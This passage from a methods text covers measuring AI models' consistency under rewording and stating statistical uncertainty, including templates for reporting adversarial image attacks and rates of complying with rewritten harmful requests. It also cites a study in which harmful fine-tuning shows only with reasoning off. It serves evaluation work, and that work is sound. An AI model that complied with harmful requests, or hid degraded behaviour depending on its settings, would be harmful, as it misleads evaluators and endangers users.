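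Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording, which was sometimes 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They interpret the difference as knowledge the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Luck could also produce some of the difference, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. A model that guesses right 20% of the time, independently on each of six wordings, gets at least one right 74% of the time.

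### Sensitivity, POSIX and XParaCon

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use two scores for language models that classify text. One, called sensitivity, is the entropy of the predicted labels over many rewordings of the instructions, divided by the largest possible entropy. With four labels, the largest possible entropy is 2 bits, so the answers A, A, A, B, C, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits, have a sensitivity of 1.37/2, or 0.69. With 14 labels, the same answers would have a sensitivity of 0.36, so sensitivities are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of labels.

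Their other score, which they call consistency, compares two different inputs that belong to the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|,

where p(c) and q(c) are the shares of rewordings under which each input gets label c. If one question about a person gets "person", "place" and "number" with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gets them with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the consistency is 0.6. Unlike sensitivity, this score requires correct labels, because the evaluator has to know which inputs belong together. A low value means that rewording affects members of the same class differently, which suggests that the instructions alone may not be to blame.

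Errica and colleagues tested models with 30 rewordings per task. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding one worked example per class lowered Llama 3 70B's sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raised its accuracy from 56.9% to 81.8%. On a similar task with three classes, the same addition made Mixtral's outputs far more stable, lowering its sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.017, but its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.2%.

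POSIX, a score by Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, uses the probabilities behind the responses. The evaluator collects the response yⱼ to each of N prompts xⱼ, and checks how much its probability changes when another prompt xᵢ replaces the one that produced it:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|.

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the response, and POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets of prompts. Suppose a model answers "A" to two wordings, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The flip rate is zero, but ψ is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. Chatterjee and colleagues count this as sensitivity because the model's confidence depends on the wording. Their score also distinguishes a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives many different wrong answers, which accuracy spread can't do. However, computing it requires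 the probability of a given response under a different prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B scored 1.12 for changes to the prompt template, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. With natural logarithms, 1.12 means that changing the template typically multiplied or divided the probability per token by about three. For open-ended instructions, paraphrasing usually had a larger effect than changing the template. Additional training to follow instructions didn't reliably lower the scores, and it raised Mistral 7B's template score from 1.22 to 1.46.

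XParaCon, from Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, uses accuracy on individual questions. Each question has three wordings, and the model answers each wording eight times with the options in different orders. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages it over all questions, and computes

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

Each extra point means the average standard deviation is half as large, and a perfectly consistent model would score infinity. Converting the scores back to standard deviations makes them easier to read. The results are for mathematics questions.

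| Model | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for consistency | 68.5% | 2.32 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.4% | 2.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.9% | 5.16 | 0.03 |

Mistral 7B scored higher on consistency than Llama 3.1 8B, although it was less than half as accurate. The comparison is also biased against Llama, because Choi kept only the questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. Because of this selection, the scores don't measure how any of these models would perform on ordinary questions.

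Training for consistency lowered Llama's accuracy here, but it can also raise accuracy. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models to agree with their own majority answers without giving them the correct labels. On average over 11 datasets, this raised agreement between prompt formats by 11.62% and F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.94%.

### How often models change their answers

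In the largest of these studies, Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, left the answer options unchanged, and recorded which option each of 34 models gave the highest probability. Averaged over the models, 15% to 30% of the questions received at least two different answers across the six versions, depending on the benchmark. Between 1.6% and 4.8% received exactly three, and fewer than 1% received all four.

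Those averages include six models that seem to have chosen the same option every time. If those six never changed an answer, the other 28 changed theirs on 18% to 36% of questions. Consistency was negatively correlated with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively correlated with it among larger models (0.79).

Most models also did worse on paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 were more accurate on the original questions than on typical mixtures of wordings. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen older benchmarks during training. A model that had seen a question could recognise its original wording and lose that advantage when the wording changed. The drop in accuracy would then be due to a fault in the benchmark as much as in the model.

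*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a wider range of alterations. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
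|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Picking the most damaging alteration after the test somewhat exaggerates these losses, because one of several results will be the lowest by chance alone. Paraphrases reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. But these are changes in average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers flip, as Faghih and colleagues' results show.

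The studies seem to disagree about whether rewording changes the ranking of models. Lunardi and colleagues found the rankings of 34 models nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Both findings can be true because the 34 models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places. Among the six models, a single swap counted as a change.

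Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. If a model gets question i right on a share pᵢ of the versions, then

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / total variance of right and wrong answers.

The steady model in the earlier example has a brittleness of 0%, and the erratic one has a brittleness of 100%. By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

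These percentages describe what kind of errors a model makes, not how many of its answers depend on the wording. They can be high even when few answers change, because the total variance shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. A model that always gets 98 questions out of 100 right and gets the other two right half of the time has a brittleness of about 51%. A model that always gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half of the time, has a brittleness of only 21%, although it wavers on ten times as many questions.

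It's unclear whether letting a model reason before answering makes it more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that long reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency in six Qwen 3 models. Lunardi and colleagues drew five chains of reasoning per question and took the majority answer. Consistency fell by about 7%, and accuracy usually rose by less than 3%. Some of the older models they tested often made up reasoning steps, and drawing several chains adds randomness, so the newer result from Faghih and colleagues is probably the better guide to current models.

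### Flips between frames, and a test of vision-language models

Image classifiers have a well-known consistency test of their own. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of frames that gradually change, for example by rotating or becoming brighter. Its main score is the flip probability, the share of frames whose label differs from that of the frame before. For m sequences of n frames each,

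flip probability = label changes between neighbouring frames / (m(n − 1)).

Suppose a classifier labels six frames pig, pig, airliner, pig, pig, pig. The label changes in two of the five steps between consecutive frames, so the flip probability is 40%. If the labels are pig, pig, pig, airliner, airliner, airliner, the label changes only once and the flip probability is 20%, although half of the frames have the wrong label. Comparing every frame with the first one would reverse the ranking, giving 20% for the first sequence and 60% for the second. ImageNet-P uses that comparison for random noise, where the frames have no natural order.

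The original paper then divides each network's flip probability by AlexNet's and calls the result the "flip rate". In papers that use this definition, a flip rate of 50% means that the network's predictions flip half as often as AlexNet's, not that half of them changed.

For vision-language models, an evaluator can keep the images fixed and reword the text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this with models that receive images of a robot's movements and rate its progress on a written instruction. Developers can use such ratings as rewards to train robots, so if the ratings depend on phrasing, the same movement could receive different rewards. Across paraphrases of an instruction, the ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.52.

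Some of that variation could have been random. To find out how much, the evaluators sent each of 300 pairs of image sequence and instruction to the same model ten times, unchanged. The average standard deviation was 0.09. Variances are squared standard deviations, so random variation would explain only about 3% of the variance across paraphrases. This estimate is rough because it averages standard deviations over several models, but the difference between the random variation and the variation across paraphrases is too large for that to matter much.

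### Repeating the same prompt

Tests of language models often lack this check, even though it can change the conclusion. If a model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, two answers to the identical prompt differ with probability

1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32.

An evaluator who sampled one answer to the original question and one to a paraphrase would see a flip rate of 32% even if the paraphrase had no effect.

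To separate the effect of rewording from random variation in sampling, evaluators can sample several answers to each wording and compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement within them. Suppose a paraphrase changes the probabilities of two possible answers from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. Two independently sampled answers would then disagree 44% of the time if they came from different wordings, and 40% of the time on average if they came from the same wording.

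| Two answers sampled from | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| the original wording, twice | 32% |
| the paraphrase, twice | 48% |
| the original wording and the paraphrase | 44% |

Repeated answers to the same wording differ 40% of the time on average, so the paraphrase accounts for only 4 points of the 44% flip rate. This excess always equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two wordings' answer probabilities, here ½(0.2² + 0.2²). It is zero only if both wordings produce the same probabilities.

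Many evaluators avoid the problem by using deterministic decoding, as Faghih and colleagues did. The model in the example would then answer A to both wordings and show no flips. But if another paraphrase lowered the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer would flip every time, although the probabilities had hardly changed. With deterministic decoding, the score reflects whether the top answer changes, and close calls can dominate it. Hosted models may also return different outputs to identical requests even with randomness turned off, so repeating some prompts is still worthwhile. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

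To attribute changed answers to a particular kind of edit, an evaluator also needs to know how often the model changes its answers after unrelated edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may be sensitivity to any edit.

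Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the edit under study with paraphrases that change about as many tokens. When they applied this baseline to an earlier study of how patients' demographics and writing style affect medical decisions, only five of 120 tests remained statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The same method did find clear gender bias on a task of inferring people's occupations from short biographies.

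Flip rates also often miss small effects. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, so no flip is counted. Yang and colleagues got much more statistical power from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the answer probabilities before and after the input is altered. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if they have no answers in common. For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02 bits.

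Mutual information has also been tried as a consistency score. It measures how well a model's answers to the original prompts predict its answers to the altered ones, and earlier work used a high value as a sign of stability. But a model that always answers A gets zero, the lowest possible score, even though it is perfectly consistent, because its answers have no variation to predict.

### When the scoring misreads the answer

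A model may give the same answer to every wording of a question and still appear inconsistent because the scoring software fails to recognize some of the answers. If a program looks for a letter and the model writes "(1)" or spells out the option, it marks a right answer as wrong. A program can also hide real changes in the answers, for instance by recording every unreadable answer as A.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that faults in scoring explain much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates each that varied the wording and the option labels. The common automatic method for scoring multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities of the options and ignores what the model would write. With that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with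 a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model compared the full answers with the correct one, the standard deviation dropped to 0.005.

(The paper gives the range under the model judge as 0.17, which can't be right. Twelve values with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

Rankings became more stable too. For the four models scored both ways on those science questions, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a much harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics benchmark, a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the model judge, so the problem is crude matching, which can be fixed without a judge.

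The same study provides the strongest evidence against a broader conclusion. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, which avoids the errors of automatic matching. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. The models decoded deterministically, so random sampling doesn't explain these differences. Hua and colleagues nonetheless take the consistency of the other 73% as confirmation that templates hardly matter.

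The two findings are compatible if a model gains about as many correct answers as it loses when the template changes, as the erratic model does. Hua and colleagues make a good case that bad scoring exaggerated the changes in average accuracy and ranking. They haven't shown that individual answers are stable, and later results from Faghih and colleagues, who graded free-form answers, suggest that they often aren't.

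The wording of a model judge's prompt can also affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this as an objection to replacing rigid matching with a judge, since the evaluator then has to measure how sensitive the judge is to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses under two equivalent sets of instructions, with 20 trials per question. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. Hua and colleagues used the simpler task, and their GPT and Gemini judges produced almost the same accuracies.

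### Rewordings that change the question

If a paraphrase changes the meaning, the model may be right to change its answer. The human checks of synonym attacks showed how often automatic edits do this. In one medical example, the pipeline in Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, chose synonyms by embedding similarity and replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

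Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used a stricter filter for reworded medical questions. The original and the rewording each had to imply the other, according to at least two of three language models trained to recognise entailment (whether one text follows from another). Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two model judges and a clinician then reviewed these, and 1,761 remained.

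The clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the paraphrases that passed the filter, so the filter let few bad ones through. The clinician didn't review the 224 that failed, some of which may have been good. A strict filter may discard the more unusual paraphrases first, which would make the test easier.

Small error rates in paraphrasing matter more when a score depends on every version of a question. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with a judge and an entailment model, and had people check about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the dataset. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, and these errors are independent, 23% of sets of five contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Such errors hardly affect average accuracy, but they could noticeably lower accuracy on the worst version of each question and raise the number of questions that get more than one answer.

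The instructions for writing the paraphrases can also cause problems. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments naturally, but one of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks the model being tested to choose the best continuation of an unfinished passage. Completing the passage first could rule out the right option or reveal it. The flip rates on their other benchmarks are similar, so this probably didn't drive the overall result, but the HellaSwag flips are weaker evidence of inconsistency.

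### Comparing answers in free text

All the counts so far depend on deciding whether two answers are the same. For free text, the evaluator has to choose how to compare answers, and this choice can affect the flip rate as much as the choice of model. The table shows the likely results of applying three comparison methods to some short medical answers.

| Two answers | Exact match | Embedding similarity | Entailment in both directions |
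|---|---|---|---|
| "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" | different | same | same |
| "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" | different | often same | different |
| "take with food" and "take with food and avoid alcohol" | different | often same | different |

Exact match takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it counts every change of phrasing as a flip. Converting answers to a standard form helps when they are short. Faghih and colleagues, for example, treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. Exact match is nearly useless for answers of a paragraph or more, since two good answers are rarely identical.

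Embedding similarity can rate two texts as similar even when a single word reverses the meaning, a problem that also arises with synonym attacks. Alkaeed and colleagues rejected it for checking medical questions for this reason. The flip rate also depends on the similarity threshold the evaluator chooses for counting two answers as the same.

Entailment handles negation better. But if one answer includes an extra detail, the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer one, so a check in both directions counts them as different. That is right if the detail is a warning about alcohol, but too strict if it is a polite closing sentence. Checking only whether the longer answer implies the shorter one would treat the answers as consistent in both cases, even though the missing warning matters. Entailment models also make mistakes, particularly on specialised or long texts.

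A model judge can apply a rule suited to the task, such as ignoring differences in style but counting a missing warning as a change. But the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors, as when a judge scores attack success. The judge's verdicts may also contradict one another. It might match "about 50" with "about 55" and "about 55" with "about 60", but not "about 50" with "about 60". The three answers then don't fall into clear groups, so the majority share and entropy have no definite value.

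Pairwise agreement still works, and here it is 2/3. Hejabi and colleagues describe an earlier study that used it with a model judge and also measured the size of the largest group of answers in which every pair agrees. Here that group has two of the three answers. A sensible check on any of these methods is to have people compare a sample of pairs, including some the method labeled the same and some it labeled different.

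### Why more paraphrases find more flips

As with random copies of an image, a high consistency score over a handful of paraphrases doesn't rule out another paraphrase that changes the answer. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, the share of questions answered the same way in every version fell with each added paraphrase, including the fifth. This steady decline is weak evidence that the paraphrases were sound, although the study presents it as a sign that they were. Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, so the share can only fall or stay level, whether the paraphrases are good or bad.

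Worst-version accuracy can only fall as the evaluator adds wordings, so a model tested on five versions will tend to look better than the same model tested on 50. Comparing it between studies therefore requires equal numbers of versions, made by the same method. If the versions are valid, worst-version accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain if an attacker could choose the wording. Flip rate and pairwise agreement are averages, so adding versions makes them more precise without systematically raising or lowering them.

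A sample of altered inputs covers only the kinds of change that the evaluator thought to include. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points of accuracy on paraphrases but 6.5 points on typos and other word-level changes, so a test that used only paraphrases would have missed the larger loss. Combining changes can lower accuracy further. When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of alteration to the same MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by up to 45%, far more than under any single alteration.

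## Stating the uncertainty of a result and the conditions behind it

An evaluator who tests a model on 50 requests usually wants to know how it would handle other requests of the same kind. A different 50 would have given a somewhat different score. For a share p of n independently drawn inputs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval as

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

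If many evaluators each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The number after the ± sign is the margin of error, which is largest for rates near 50%.

| Inputs tested | Margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. On 50 inputs, models that score 48% and 56% could easily be equally good.

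The interval around a score expresses uncertainty about inputs outside the test set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) calls a model's performance on the benchmark's questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". If a classifier and an attack are both deterministic, the score on 10,000 test images has no sampling error for those images, and it needs an interval only when used to estimate performance on other images. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ in general.

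### Small samples and zero successes

The formula is unreliable for small samples. *PriorProof* (2026), which tests a measure of how novel mathematical proofs are, reports one group with 16 correct judgements out of 19. The formula would give an interval from 68% to 101%. The paper instead uses the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, and reports 62.4% to 94.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, though the choice of interval makes little difference with thousands of inputs.

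The standard formula for the margin of error fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose 50 independent trials produce no success. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 4% or 5%. For n trials, this limit is approximately 3/n. A two-sided interval such as Wilson's reaches about 7%, because it also allows for errors in the other direction. To rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 trials without a success.

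### Comparing two models on the same inputs

When two models are tested on the same inputs, only the inputs that one gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better. For example, *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 test cases. Both methods are right on seven and wrong on four, so the evidence comes from the other nine, where the new method is right on eight and the old one is right on one.

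McNemar's test uses only the nine cases on which the two methods disagree, which split eight to one. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. Of the 512 possible outcomes, 20 are at least as lopsided as eight to one in either direction, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039. More disagreements can be weaker evidence if they split more evenly. For example, *PriorProof* reports a split of 15 to 8, with a p-value of 0.21.

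Ignoring the pairing wastes information. Suppose two classifiers face the same attack on 1,000 images, with these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 440 | 60 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 470 |

Their accuracies are 50% and 47%. With only those totals, an evaluator would have to treat them as separate samples, and the margin on the 3-point difference would be 4.4 points. With the table, the margin is 1.9 points, so the difference is clear. The attack alters the images differently for each model, but pairing by the original image still works because an image that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes the result for each input.

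Kotawala (2026) applied paired tests to two public language-model leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Across 40 pairs of models on one leaderboard, an unpaired comparison would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Even with pairing, some gaps were hard to interpret. For example, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 or 0.054 depending on the version of McNemar's test.

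Comparing many models also makes false differences more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore recommends both pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 15 and requires a p-value below 0.0033 for each pair.

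### Resampling by question

A test with 100 questions and ten paraphrases of each gives 1,000 answers, but they are not independent. If the model gets either all or none of each question's paraphrases right, only one answer per question adds information. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is then 9.8 percentage points, rather than the 3.1 that 1,000 independent answers would give.

Real data usually fall between these extremes. Miller examined MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping them by problem raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 answers therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones would. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping answers by passage tripled the standard error.

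An evaluator can get an interval for a flip rate, or almost any other consistency score, by resampling whole questions:

1. Group all the answers by original question.
2. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all ten answers to every question drawn.
3. Compute the score on this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

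To compare two models, the evaluator keeps both models' answers to each question together so that the comparison can be paired. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons. Its routines are all decades old, so evaluators have little reason to omit them.

Kaplan (2026) resamples this way in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Two of its tests each have 30 questions with six paraphrases per question, so the 180 prompts in each test count as 30 independent units, which is still a small number. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both resampling and the usual correction for grouped data gave intervals that were too narrow with little data, while a Bayesian model of the groups did well.

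Repeated answers to the same wording have a similar limit, because they reduce the randomness within each question but not the differences between questions. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, taking two answers per question lowers the variance of the average score by a third, and taking four lowers it by half. No number of answers can lower it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, the money is better spent on new questions.

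### An interval for the median when some searches fail

For minimal perturbations, the evaluator can give an interval for the median size even when some searches fail. They sort the sizes that the attack found and put the failed searches last. With 100 images, the 95% interval runs from the 40th entry to the 61st. Each image has an even chance of falling below the true median, so there is a 96.5% probability that between 40 and 60 of them do. For other sample sizes, the ends of the interval are about √n places on either side of the middle.

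Suppose the search stops at 16/255. Three imaginary models might give these results, in units of 1/255:

| Failed searches out of 100 | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.2 | 5.1 to 7.8 |
| 45 | 9.5 | 7.0 to above 16 |
| 60 | above 16 | 14.8 to above 16 |

In the second row, the 61st entry is a failed search, so the interval has no upper limit. Dropping the 45 failures would hide this by giving a finite interval around a much smaller median.

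If searches stop at different limits, the evaluator can borrow from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine language models whose correct answers they challenged up to eight times. They treated a conversation without an error as one whose first error, if any, lay beyond the eighth challenge. The share surviving to step t is

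S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ),

where each h is the share of the cases still under test that fail at that step. Suppose an attack fools a model on 20 of 100 images within 4/255. The evaluator then runs out of time for 30 of the others and continues with the remaining 50, of which 25 fail by 8/255. The estimated accuracy at 8/255 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Counting the 30 unfinished images as robust would give 55%. The estimate assumes that the evaluator didn't choose which images to drop by how robust they looked.

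The analogy with patients is less exact for images, because a search that finds no successful perturbation below 16/255 may have missed one, whereas a conversation that survives eight challenges did survive them. All these intervals therefore describe the perturbation sizes that this attack would find on other images, and the true median may lie below the whole interval.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

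Testing on more inputs reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by a weak attack. Croce and Hein tested a defence called adversarial interpolation, which had an accuracy of 71.40% under one attack and 36.45% under AutoAttack. On 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval around the first figure is 70.5% to 72.3%, and the AutoAttack figure is about 34 points below its lower end.

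The upper end of such an interval is still useful, since the true accuracy is very unlikely to exceed 72.3%. Only a proof can give a lower limit. For one of the certified CIFAR-10 networks, proofs and counterexamples put the true accuracy on 10,000 images between 35.49% and 36.83%. Adding the sampling margin at each end gives a range of 34.6% to 37.8% for similar images, which allows for both sampling error and the gap between the proofs and the counterexamples.

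For free text, a judge's mistakes can shift the rate in either direction, so neither end of the interval is reliable. An interval also can't fix a comparison of two different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients would make the estimates more precise, but the comparison would still be invalid.

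### Choosing the best result on the test inputs

Suppose an attack has ten settings, each of which would succeed on 30% of requests in the long run. On 50 requests, the measured rates will scatter around 30%, and the highest of the ten will average about 40% if their errors are independent. An evaluator who reports only the highest rate therefore overstates that setting's success by about ten points on average, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for the selection. With 1,000 requests, the overstatement is about two points. A developer who picks the best of ten model versions by their measured accuracy under attack overstates that version's robustness for the same reason.

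Combining several attacks image by image doesn't cause this problem. Each success is a real error, unless the model is randomized or the judge is unreliable.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of inputs and report results on another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to them. The percentages don't suit small tests. If a quarter of 200 requests are kept for the final result, that leaves 50, and the margin of error is back to 14 points. The guidance adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its share, so it is better to tune on fewer items when data are scarce.

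In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two showed the clearest changes. Kaplan therefore chose those two, wrote new questions for them, and reported only the results on the new questions. It is also good practice to separate the comparisons that researchers fixed in writing before the main test from those they thought of later, as the tables in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) do.

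### Two model reports

The numbers below are invented. The image report begins: "The model correctly classified 5,230 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (52.3%) under attack and 8,910 without an attack." The language report begins: "The model complied with 36 of 400 harmful requests (9.0%) in at least one of ten tries."

| Item | Image result | Language result | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
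| Allowed changes | any change to pixel values, measured by ℓ∞ | automated rewriting that keeps the request's meaning | that the model also resists other kinds of attack |
| Attacker's knowledge | the model's parameters and the full defence | the text of the responses only | that a score against a weak attacker holds against a strong one |
| Budget | 8/255 | up to 200 words per rewritten request | that scores at different budgets are comparable |
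| Queries or tries | AutoAttack's standard settings, then an adaptive attack with 1,000 steps and five restarts | ten rewrites, one response to each; with ten tries, the unaltered requests succeeded on four of 400 | that extra tries are a better attack |
| Denominator | all 10,000 images, including 1,090 that the model gets wrong without an attack | all 400 requests, none of them used to tune the attack | that 52.3% is the share of initially correct images that survive (which is 58.7%) |
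| Scoring rule | correct only if the label is right after every attack | success if a judge model flags a response and two people agree that it gives the forbidden help | that every response without a refusal is harmful |
| Software version | model file, attack library, code version and random seed | model version, provider, date, temperature, reasoning setting, and the judge's version and instructions | that a changed default or an updated model is a change in robustness |
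| 95% interval | 51.3% to 53.3%, for similar images under these attacks | 6.6% to 12.2% (Wilson), counting each request once | that small gaps are real, or that 4,000 responses are 4,000 independent tests |

It is easy to overlook whether a model was tested with reasoning on or off, but this setting can change the conclusion. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

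The language report also needs a line about successes that the judge missed. Suppose the judge flagged nothing on 348 of the requests, and people read every response to 50 of those and found no success. The success rate among the 348 could still be about 6%. That would add about 20 successful requests and raise the overall rate from 9% to 14%, above the top of the stated interval.
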